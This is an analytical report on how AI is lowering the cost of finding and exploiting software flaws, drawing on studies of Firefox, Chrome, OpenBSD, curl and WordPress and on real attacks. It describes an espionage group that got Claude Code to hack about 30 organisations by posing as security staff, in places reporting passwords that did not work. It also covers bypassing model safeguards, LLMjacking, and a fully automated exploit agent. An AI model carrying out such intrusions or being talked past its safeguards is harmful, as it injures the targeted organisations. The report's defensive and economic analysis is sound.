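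The date of the failed attempt is unclear. Xint describes it as eight months before the $4.24 result, which would put it in January, but also says that the flaw was "out of reach in May". Both statements could be true if the best model in May also failed. The tenfold drop in cost from July to September doesn't depend on that date. A percentage drop from $350 to $4.24 would not be meaningful, because the $350 attempt failed.

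Xint, which sells AI-based vulnerability scanning, chose the flaw. It tried seven models and gives the cost of the one that found the flaw most cheaply. An attacker who didn't know which model that was might have to pay for several. A single flaw is also a small sample, since models may improve quickly on one kind of flaw while still missing others.

### Comparing agents with people

In June 2026, RAND compared AI with people on the same tasks, which Xint and Quantro did not do in their cost studies. RAND's results therefore bear more directly on whether AI can replace skilled labour. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier RAND experiment in which people attempted hacking exercises, some using AI chatbots from August 2025. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, including some with a security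 background. They had eight hours but almost never solved the harder exercises, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and the human supervisor did little besides handle unresponsive processes.

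At $50 an hour, eight hours of a participant's time would cost $400, and the participant usually wouldn't solve a harder exercise. The agent's success where these people usually failed matters more than the money saved. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggested that small groups lack the skill to develop elite exploits more than they lack the money. Agents now give anyone who can install the program the skill to do the tasks in RAND's exercises, which are much easier than developing elite exploits.

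The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about labour in general. The people used chatbots from 2025 and the agents used models from 2026, so it doesn't show how people would do with current tools. It also left out professional attackers, who might have solved the exercises quickly, so it shows that an agent can supply skills that amateurs lack, but not how many hours of work an agent saves an expert.

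The exercises also had no defenders watching for an attack. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders because agents now solve most exercises that lack them. They also saw one model use another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. An attacker might likewise save money on a system someone else has already broken into, but in a test such help makes a task look cheaper than it would be from a clean start.

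### How fast the cost of a fixed task falls

In the two best comparisons, costs fell about tenfold within a few months. They fell roughly thirteenfold for the Firefox exploits, if the estimate of Mythos Preview's costs is right, and tenfold for the Chrome flaw that Xint used. Costs can't keep falling at either rate. If Xint's cost kept falling tenfold every two months for a year, finding the flaw would cost less than a thousandth of a cent, which is too little to pay for reading the relevant code.

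The formula for the expected cost per success explains why the cost falls steeply at first. In the Firefox test, the rise in the success rate from 0.8 to 72.4 percent alone divided the cost by 90. A further rise to 100 percent would divide it by only 1.4. After that, the cost can fall only if models use fewer tokens or tokens become cheaper. The cost of each task therefore falls very rapidly soon after a model first becomes able to do it, and researchers are likely to publish results from that period.

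In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of older Chrome flaws. Mythos Preview had exploited less than half of them in May. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42 percent of tasks, compared with 30 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used substantially fewer output tokens.

OpenAI doesn't say what these runs cost. GPT-6 Astra's list prices are $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice those of Opus 4.6, so it would have to use half as many tokens to cost the same per run. Since its success rate is far higher, its cost per exploit is almost certainly lower on the older flaws, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate how much lower.

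GPT-6 Astra did much worse on recent flaws. Because models may have seen discussions of older flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It scored 39 percent, up from 5.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap between 100 and 39 percent. Still, the newer test is closer to what an attacker faces when trying to break into up-to-date software. If 39 percent is the chance of success per run, each exploit takes about two and a half runs on average rather than one.

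The cost of a campaign may fall more slowly than the cost of a fixed task, partly because attackers can use a flaw against fewer targets as patches are installed, while researchers can test the same flaw for years. Software makers also add defences and use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, so new exploits may become harder to build.

Attackers may also have to pay for access to a model that will write exploits. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards, but the released version refuses to write exploits. An attacker would have to bypass those safeguards or use a weaker model without them. Test results don't include the effort of bypassing safeguards or the weaker model's extra failed runs.

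Cheaper exploits reduce only one part of a campaign's cost. If a campaign spends $10,000 on the exploit and $40,000 on infrastructure, delivery and work inside the victim's network, making the exploit ten times cheaper reduces the total from $50,000 to $41,000, a saving of 18 percent. Another tenfold fall in the exploit's cost reduces the total only to $40,100. If the exploit instead cost $40,000 and everything else cost $10,000, the first tenfold fall would reduce the total from $50,000 to $14,000.

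## What open-ended AI searches for new flaws cost

Exploit tests such as those on Firefox and Chrome start from a known flaw. An attacker who wants a zero-day has to find the flaw first, and pays for the runs that find nothing. Anthropic and several security firms have published what such searches cost them, but their totals mostly leave out the cost of having people check the results.

### OpenBSD and FFmpeg

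About a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 per run. The worst flaw that Carlini and colleagues report from this search is 27 years old and lies in the code that handles TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. It lets an attacker repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections. These crashes could take a company's network offline, but the flaw wouldn't let the attacker run code or copy files.

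The search also produced several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues interpret "several dozen" as 24 to 48, which puts the average cost per finding below $833 for 24 findings or below $417 for 48. If half of the findings were duplicates or harmless, the cost per useful flaw would double.

The run that found the crash flaw cost under $50, a figure that Carlini and colleagues warn "only makes sense with full hindsight". Learning which file held the flaw also meant paying for the other runs.

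A later headline, Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), compares $25 of computing with a $500,000 exploit for the website software WordPress. The $500,000 is a price rather than a cost, and the $25 is also a hindsight figure if it covers only the run that succeeded.

An attacker planning a search like the one on OpenBSD has to budget for more than the expected cost of finding a flaw. Suppose each run costs $20 and has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw as serious as the crash flaw. The expected cost of finding one is $20,000, but an attacker who spends that much has a 37 percent chance of finding none. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes 2,995 runs, or about $60,000.

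The one in 1,000 rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single success. At the 95 percent confidence level, one success in 1,000 runs is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 39,500, so the expected cost of a success could range from $3,600 to $790,000. Carlini and colleagues also chose OpenBSD as one of three examples from a much larger effort. People tend to choose striking results, so a typical project might yield less for the same money.

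The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although each had its own file. If the thousand runs covered a thousand files and only one held the flaw, the cost depends on how often the model finds the flaw when it searches that file. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time, two passes through all the files cost $40,000 and give a 96 percent chance of finding the flaw. At 20 percent, reaching a 95 percent chance takes 14 passes, which cost $280,000.

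In 1,000 runs, the search found no flaw that would let an attacker take over OpenBSD machines. This suggests a true success rate below about 3 in 1,000, so the expected cost of finding such a flaw is probably at least $6,700. The result sets no upper limit on that cost, because OpenBSD may not contain a flaw of this kind that Mythos Preview can find. The model did find one in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and built an exploit that gives full control to an outsider who hasn't logged in.

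Carlini and colleagues describe a larger test at Anthropic that gives a success rate for serious flaws but no cost. They ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, and in ten cases it took complete control of what the program did next. That is one success in 700 runs, with a plausible range of 1 in 380 to 1 in 1,460, which is much narrower than the range for OpenBSD. If these runs also cost $20 each, the test cost $140,000, or $14,000 per success. Opus 4.6 had no successes of this kind on the same projects, so the same spending on that model would have produced only less serious crashes.

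Carlini and colleagues also searched FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to process video. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000. If that means 300 to 700 runs, each cost $14 to $33, close to the OpenBSD figure. Their main example is a 16-year-old flaw that writes a few bytes outside the program's memory, which they think would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model found several other important vulnerabilities, but without a full count, the cost per flaw is unknown.

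### Costs beyond the model

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a defender's search into five parts: generation, validation, impact (showing what an attacker could do with a flaw), remediation (the patch and its tests) and triage (the maintainers' review and release work). Model use falls only under generation.

Dividing by the number of reports would make a search look cheap, since most reports may be useless. Pesoli and colleagues instead divide by the number that survive each check:

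cost per validated finding = (generation + validation) / (reports × share that are vulnerabilities)

cost per exploitable finding = (generation + validation + impact) / (reports × share that are vulnerabilities × share of those that are exploitable)

An attacker can skip remediation and triage and cut back on validation. Assessing impact is harder to avoid because it leads directly into building the exploit.

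An attacker who skips two of the five parts doesn't necessarily pay less for a search than a defender. Suppose a search costs $10,000 and produces 100 reports, which an expert at $150 an hour checks in an hour each, for $15,000. Twenty are real vulnerabilities. A defender then spends eight hours fixing each one and releasing the fix, for $24,000, and pays $49,000 in total, or $2,450 per fixed flaw. An attacker spends ten hours on each to see what it allows, for $30,000, and finds that four are exploitable. The attacker pays $55,000 in total, or $13,750 per exploitable flaw. The attacker's cost per flaw is higher because 16 of the 20 vulnerabilities are of no use to them, while the defender benefits from fixing all 20.

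Most of the attacker's $55,000 is labour. If AI agents could do the checking and the impact work for a tenth of the price, the total would fall to $14,500, or $3,625 per exploitable flaw. If people still did that work, making the original search ten times cheaper would save only $9,000.

### Firefox

A search of Firefox by Claude Opus 4.6 provides real numbers for some of these parts. Over two weeks in early 2026, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Firefox's developer, Mozilla. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity. That is about five reports per vulnerability and eight per high-severity one.

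Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 reports were true positives, so the 19.6 percent acceptance rate doesn't mean the rest were false alarms. Besides the 22 vulnerabilities, Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 90 other bugs, most of which have since been fixed. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes these 90 as non-security problems such as crashes and logic errors.

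Mozilla had also encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, even crashes that Anthropic wasn't sure mattered for security. Stricter selection would have raised the acceptance rate without changing what the model found. But an attacker has little use for the 90 ordinary bugs, so the acceptance rate is a better guide for attackers than the true-positive rate.

Anthropic hasn't published the cost of the search, so Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for illustration, or $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. Anthropic did say that finding these flaws cost an order of magnitude less than exploiting them. Its exploits cost about $2,000 each, so finding each flaw would have cost about $200. The whole search would then have cost about $4,400 if Anthropic meant the 22 vulnerabilities, or $22,400 if it meant all 112 bugs, which suggests the assumed range is about right.

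Pesoli and colleagues assume that validating a report takes half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking the 112 reports would then cost $5,600 to $56,000. Adding their range for the search gives a total of $10,600 to $76,000, or about $480 to $3,450 per accepted vulnerability and $760 to $5,430 per high-severity one. These are not the costs of usable exploits, since Opus 4.6 exploited only two of the flaws.

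The true validation cost was probably towards the lower end. Each report of a security bug came with a minimal test case, which Mozilla says let its team verify the problem quickly. Its engineers began adding fixes to the code within hours.

Even so, people were much slower than the model. Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers then checked it in turn, and by the time they submitted it, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

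### Validation at scale

The backlog has grown since Anthropic extended its searches to other open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities that its models find, with these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
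| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Checking the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed would cost between $1.6 million and $15.8 million at the rates Pesoli and colleagues assume. The lower amount would pay for about 79,000 more runs like those on OpenBSD, at up to $20 per run.

Anthropic has sped up disclosure partly by sending 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside review. In some cases the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 percent of findings had reached a maintainer five months into Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with selected organisations. By November the share was 13 percent.

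Of the findings the firms reviewed, 94.2 percent were valid. That figure includes flaws that would be of little use to an attacker, either because they had already been reported or because a maintainer is unlikely to fix them, for instance when the affected code isn't normally reachable.

Anthropic reports that, in an earlier count of 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, 90.6 percent were valid but only 62.4 percent were actually high or critical. The cost per serious flaw should therefore be about 1.6 times what the model's ratings suggest. In an initial sample of 198 reports, however, Carlini and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

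Slow patching benefits attackers. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. An attacker who independently found one of the unpatched flaws could have used it against up-to-date software.

### Cheaper searches

Other groups have reported much lower costs per flaw. The security company depthfirst, which did not have access to Mythos Preview, searched FFmpeg after Google and Anthropic had done so. Its *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* reports 21 new vulnerabilities for about $1,000, or $48 each. The company's agent produced a triggering input for each flaw, and the company developed one flaw into a building block for running code remotely.

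depthfirst points out that it spent a tenth of what Anthropic did. Cheaper models and a better scaffold may explain the difference. Anthropic gave its model a one-paragraph prompt, whereas depthfirst's agent first maps where outside data enters the program, then follows that data through the code. An easier target can't explain the difference, because Google and Anthropic had already reported some of FFmpeg's flaws, so new ones should have been harder to find by then.

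The $1,000 excludes the cost of building the agent. If the company had spent $500,000 on development and used the agent on 100 projects, each search would have cost $6,000 in total, and each FFmpeg flaw $286. An attacker could avoid the development cost only by using someone else's scaffold. The two searches may also have found flaws of different severity, which the totals don't measure.

Flaws in WordPress plugins cost even less to find. There are more than one million of these website add-ons, and many are maintained by volunteers without a security budget. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built a search system in three days and found over 300 critical vulnerabilities in 72 hours. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, each vulnerability cost about $20 on average.

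The published figures for this search are hard to reconcile. At $20 each, 300 flaws cost $6,000. The system's log shows about 222 million tokens, which would put the average cost at $27 per million. Anthropic charged less than that, $25 per million, even for Opus 4.6's output tokens, and most of an agent's tokens are input, which is cheaper. The $20 may include other expenses, or the log may cover only part of the search.

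Human checking cost more than the model. Each flaw took the researchers 30 to 60 minutes to verify, even though the system had already tested its reports automatically and removed over 80 percent of the false positives. At $100 an hour, that adds $50 to $100 per flaw, for a total of $70 to $120. The 300 flaws would have taken 150 to 300 hours to check, far longer than the search itself.

Steven Yu, one of the researchers, warned that the result doesn't mean $20 will buy a flaw in any given WordPress site. The system could search a huge number of plugins and collect whatever flaws it found. An attacker targeting one site has only that site's plugins to search, and they may be among the better ones.

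In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, the average cost per task was also low, at $152. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the competing AI systems had to find and repair them. The $152 includes the cost of repairs, which an attacker wouldn't make. But it is a cost per task rather than per flaw, it leaves out what the teams spent on building their systems, and the search was easier because the programs were certain to contain flaws.

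| Search | Model cost | Result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | Under $417–833 per finding |
| FFmpeg, Mythos Preview | About $10,000 | Several important flaws, no full count | Unknown |
| FFmpeg, depthfirst | About $1,000 | 21 flaws | $48 per flaw |
| WordPress plugins | About $6,000, if $20 per flaw | Over 300 flaws | $20 per flaw |
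| DARPA contest | Total not comparable | Planted flaws found and repaired | $152 per task |

Much of the spread comes from how many findable flaws the code still contains. At $20 per run, a flaw costs $40 if every second run finds one and $800 if one run in 40 does. Careful programming and fixes from earlier searches both reduce the number of flaws. OpenBSD's developers have spent decades on security, while many plugin authors have never had their code reviewed for it.

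The cost of review also depends on the kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues found no false positives among FFmpeg's memory errors, but plugin flaws more often involve missing permission checks or unsafe database queries, which a person has to judge. Targets that are cheap to search can therefore be fairly expensive to review. Yu also found that the agent stopped when an attack required something it didn't have, such as a valid user account or a code sent by text message. An attacker would have to supply those at additional cost.

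### A heavily searched target

The most cited evidence against a dramatic fall in search costs comes from curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the project's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026) writes that someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code in May and sent the project a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, rating it low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that the documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

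The cost of the scan isn't public, but it could have been low. At the cost per line of Anthropic's search of FFmpeg, which has about 1.5 million lines, the scan would have cost around $1,200. An attacker would have got nothing of value for that money.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen published vulnerabilities. The easy flaws were gone before the model arrived, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on software that has been searched less thoroughly. Stenberg acknowledges that it may do much better elsewhere.

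Curl still had many flaws after the scan. In June the project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, and *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) credits the security firm AISLE with finding six of them. The October release was to fix another 22. One was of high severity, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 in its entire history up to May.

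A single unsuccessful scan is therefore weak evidence that further searching would find nothing. An attacker who stopped after the May result would have missed the serious flaw. Many independent researchers searched curl during the year, and nobody has added up what they spent before one of them found it.

Anthropic scanned curl again in the autumn and reported 45 vulnerabilities on 5 November. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says that the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The change recommended in one of the rejected reports would have introduced the flaw that the report described. So 91 percent of the reports described real defects, close to the 94.2 percent that outside firms found across Anthropic's other searches, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities by the project's standards.

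The team had made those standards stricter by deciding to dismiss problems that were very unlikely to arise in practice, which lowers the confirmation rate for reasons unrelated to the model. Still, a valid finding is not always a useful vulnerability, and dividing a search's cost by the number of valid findings could underestimate the cost per useful vulnerability by a factor of eight on a target like curl.

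Checking the 45 reports would cost $2,250 to $22,500, or $450 to $4,500 for each confirmed vulnerability, if each report took half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. Curl's maintainers do this work rather than Anthropic, largely by giving their time, and the load became so heavy that they refused all vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October they have asked people to file less serious ones publicly, so that others can help. An attacker using the same model would avoid this cost, but would have to work out alone which of the 45 claims were worth pursuing.

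### More flaws or more spending

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, looked at serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, just after Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview. This rise doesn't by itself show that each flaw has become cheaper to find.

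Spending on searches rose at the same time. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in model use. If participants spent all of it on searches and got as many findings per dollar as Anthropic did on OpenBSD, they would get at least 120,000 findings without any improvement in the model. Epoch AI is therefore unsure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, although it judges the model a major advance in writing exploits.

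Mozilla's later work raises the same difficulty. Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. The earlier search with Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity flaws. But Pesoli and colleagues note that Mozilla had built Mythos Preview into its existing testing system, which ran many machines in parallel and removed duplicates automatically. The increase from 14 to 180 therefore reflects a better model, a better scaffold and probably a larger budget. The cost of neither search is public.

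Epoch AI also cites AISLE's claim that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Searches would cost far less than Anthropic's if small models could find such flaws unaided, but that is much harder than recognising a known flaw. Pesoli and colleagues argue that once a tester knows which part of the program is affected, most of the search is over. They suggest measuring how long a system takes, and how much it spends, before its first useful finding in code where nobody has pointed it to a flaw.

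A fair comparison would give two models the same budget, scaffold and previously unsearched code, then count the vulnerabilities that maintainers accept. Without such a comparison, the best evidence that Mythos Preview is better at searching is the quality of its reports. Epoch AI finds that it produces fewer false positives than earlier models and judges severity better, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

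Better reports mainly reduce the cost of checking. If an expert spends an hour at $150 on each report, raising the valid share from 50 to 94 percent cuts the cost per valid finding from $300 to $160. An attacker with thousands of possible victims can check little, so they would save less than an attacker with a single well-monitored target.

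## What attacks in the wild show about cost

Researchers and security firms publish the costs of their tests and searches, but attackers don't publish theirs. Investigators' accounts of real attacks can still show how much of the work AI has taken over, what people continue to do, and how often attackers need an exploit.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state, and "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

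The group had built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of the model. The operators chose the targets and posed as employees of security firms so that the model would take part. The model then scanned networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the copied data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

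People approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to copy. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing 1 to 4 hours of the model's work. In another, the model took 2 to 6 hours to extract a database and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

Even if all 30 targets had reached the exploitation stage, approvals like the first would have taken one to five hours, or $91 to $455 at the EternalBlue rate of $91 an hour. In both examples, the person spent 3 to 6 percent as much time as the model. Anthropic's estimate of the human share of total effort is higher, at 10 to 20 percent, probably because it includes other work, such as choosing targets. If that share measures working time, the group needed 10 to 20 percent of the labour of a manual campaign. This saving doesn't account for what the group spent on the model or on building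 the framework.

Anthropic disclosed no amounts of money, including what the accounts cost, and didn't say how many tokens the group used. It couldn't see the group's salaries or how long the framework took to build. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools, so its own development work went mainly into connecting them to the model.

If "a handful" means three to five, the attackers broke into 10 to 17 percent of their targets, and the cost per successful intrusion was six to ten times the average cost per target. At $1,000 per target, for example, the campaign would have cost $30,000, or $6,000 to $10,000 per successful intrusion.

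The model also created extra work for its operators. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Two criminal cases from 2026

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check at login, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). An attacker using it would normally still need a password.

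The group planned to use the exploit against many victims but made errors that probably interfered with that plan. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company's discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" the attack. No one has published what the exploit cost, and a low figure would mean little if the attack earned nothing. The case also doesn't show that AI enabled newcomers to carry out such attacks, since Google told The Next Web that the group already had a strong record of mass exploitation.

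The second case was more automated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers call exploit_agent. The system compares widely used software before and after each patch, infers the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and uses it, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

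Google gives no cost for this attack either. But the system starts from patches, so its operators avoid the expense of an open-ended search like Anthropic's on OpenBSD. The system also leaves conspicuous traces, which suggests its operators put little effort into hiding it.

### More exploitation and lower costs

The wider trend is clearer than the cost of any one attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. The table uses its figures as reported by Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

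| Flaws that attackers exploited | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Total that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

Google's researchers think most of the growth comes from n-days, perhaps because attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches and published exploit code than look for new flaws. The totals roughly support this. Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, which leaves 37 n-days, or about three a month. The same subtraction gives six to seven a month in 2026. The monthly rate of n-days therefore about doubled, but on these rounded figures n-days account for only about half of the growth.

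Cheaper exploits would produce this pattern, but so would other changes. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so attackers had far more to choose from. They exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Investigators may also have become better at spotting exploitation. The table counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw used against one company counts as much as one used against a thousand.

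Higher returns can also make an exploit worth using even if its cost hasn't changed. Suppose an n-day exploit costs $10,000 and each break-in earns $150 after other expenses. With 50 unpatched victims the attacker loses $2,500, but with 100 the attacker makes $5,000. If companies patch more slowly, more victims stay vulnerable and exploitation rises.

Speed is somewhat better evidence, because it limits how much labour can have gone into an exploit. An AI agent built by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within the week. Three people working eight hours a day for four days would put in 96 hours, which would cost about $8,700 at $91 an hour. A larger team or a head start would raise that figure, but the work was clearly cheap. It is less clear whether AI made it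 cheap, since skilled researchers could already turn some patches into exploits within days.

In October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a patch for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably written by AI. Such exploits cost almost nothing to write, but an attacker still has to pay to find out which ones work.

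Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google's researchers attribute the difference largely to people directing AI systems at sensitive software. The difference doesn't show that AI finds serious flaws more cheaply than trivial ones.

Google later counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, twice the monthly average for earlier in the year. If the higher rate lasts, it will be harder to explain with n-days. A single month is weak evidence, though, because one group can use several zero-days in the same operation.

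### The cheapest reliable route

An exploit is only one way into a network, and an attacker with a choice will take the cheapest route that is reliable enough. Suppose that phoning a company's help desk and posing as an employee costs $300 per attempt and works 2 percent of the time, for an expected cost of $15,000 per success. An exploit that costs $50,000 and has an 80 percent chance of working has an expected cost of $62,500 per success, so the attacker would choose to phone the help desk.

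If AI reduces the cost of the exploit to $20,000, the expected cost of using it falls to $25,000, and the attacker still uses phone calls. If the exploit costs $4,000, the expected cost falls to $5,000, and the attacker switches to it. The exploit has become $46,000 cheaper, but the attacker saves only $10,000, because the expected cost of phone calls was already $15,000. AI can also make the calls cheaper, and the cost of the exploit would then have to fall further before the attacker switched.

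Exploits better suit attackers who can spread the cost over many victims than those who target one company and can get in by deceiving its staff.

The table shows how common the alternatives were in intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The figures come from *M-Trends 2026* (2026) and cover only the intrusions where Mandiant could tell how the attacker got in.

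| How the intrusion began | Share |
|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% |
| Voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone) | 11% |
| Access that another group had already gained | 10% |
| Stolen credentials, such as passwords | 9% |
| Compromised websites and malicious advertisements | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insider | 6% |
| Compromised supplier or other third party | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Verizon's annual study found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploit, almost the same share as Mandiant found (Verizon, 2026). Exploits ranked ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. The shares differed much more in the 2025 editions, at 20 percent for Verizon and 33 percent for Mandiant.

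Mandiant's and Verizon's figures differ partly because the two companies study different victims. Mandiant uses its own investigations, so organisations that can afford outside experts probably dominate its data. Verizon pools more than 22,000 breaches from many contributors, and its latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). For example, if exploits started a third of break-ins at large organisations and 15 percent at small ones, a sample that was about 70 percent small organisations would give Verizon's earlier figure of 20 percent.

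Definitions also affect these figures. When attackers use access that an earlier group gained, Mandiant counts it as a separate route, but another analyst might trace the intrusion to the exploit or password that the earlier group used. Credential abuse fell from 22 to 13 percent in Verizon's data (Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*), partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story (Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026)).

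Cheaper exploits probably don't explain the rise in Verizon's share from 20 to 31 percent. The data predate the latest AI models, and Verizon's researchers think the rise owes more to companies falling behind on patches than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Mandiant's share barely moved. Cheaper exploits should have raised it too, unless the extra attacks mostly hit smaller organisations that don't hire Mandiant. Mandiant also doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

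Stolen passwords are also useful after the attacker gets in. Credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of the breaches Verizon studied, but it occurred at some point in 39 percent, according to Passwork, which sells a password manager. An attacker who gets in with a cheaper exploit instead of a stolen password may still need passwords later.

### Why a zero-day's price overstates the cost of entry

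About two-thirds of the intrusions in Mandiant's table began without an exploit, so the price of a zero-day can't be used to estimate what those attackers paid. Many of the other attackers didn't pay that price either, because they used flaws that were already public.

The three flaws Mandiant most often saw exploited in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, all started as zero-days. But at least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch, and six more did afterwards. For Microsoft's SharePoint, the numbers were at least two before and three after. On these counts, nine of the 15 groups arrived after the patch, when they could study the patch instead of finding or buying a secret flaw.

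The groups that did have a zero-day could spread its cost across victims. The attackers who exploited the Oracle flaw stole documents from a number of companies and then sent those companies extortion emails. If such a group pays $1 million for an exploit and uses it to break into 50 companies, the exploit costs $20,000 per company.

Other attackers buy access from a specialist. SecurityWeek reports that the median time between a first group's break-in and its handover of access to a second group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's researchers think the first group often installs the second group's malicious software directly instead of advertising the access for sale. The second group's cost of entry is whatever it pays the first group, which may have broken in using a zero-day, an old flaw or a deceptive advertisement.

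The full price of a zero-day is a reasonable estimate of the cost for an attacker who has to break into one well-defended target, can't use the exploit elsewhere and has no cheaper way in. An intelligence agency that wants access to one person's phone may be in that position, but a ransomware group that will attack any company able to pay usually isn't.

### Costs that remain when flaws are cheap

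An attacker who gets vulnerabilities for almost nothing still has to pay for a capable model, unless someone else pays. No public report of a 2026 attack gives the attacker's own spending on AI. The closest figures come from thefts of model access, known as LLMjacking, in which criminals use a company's account and the company pays the bill.

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Some groups specialise in stealing access and others in reselling it. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which criminals sold unlimited use of AI models for $60 while a victim received a bill for almost $1 million.

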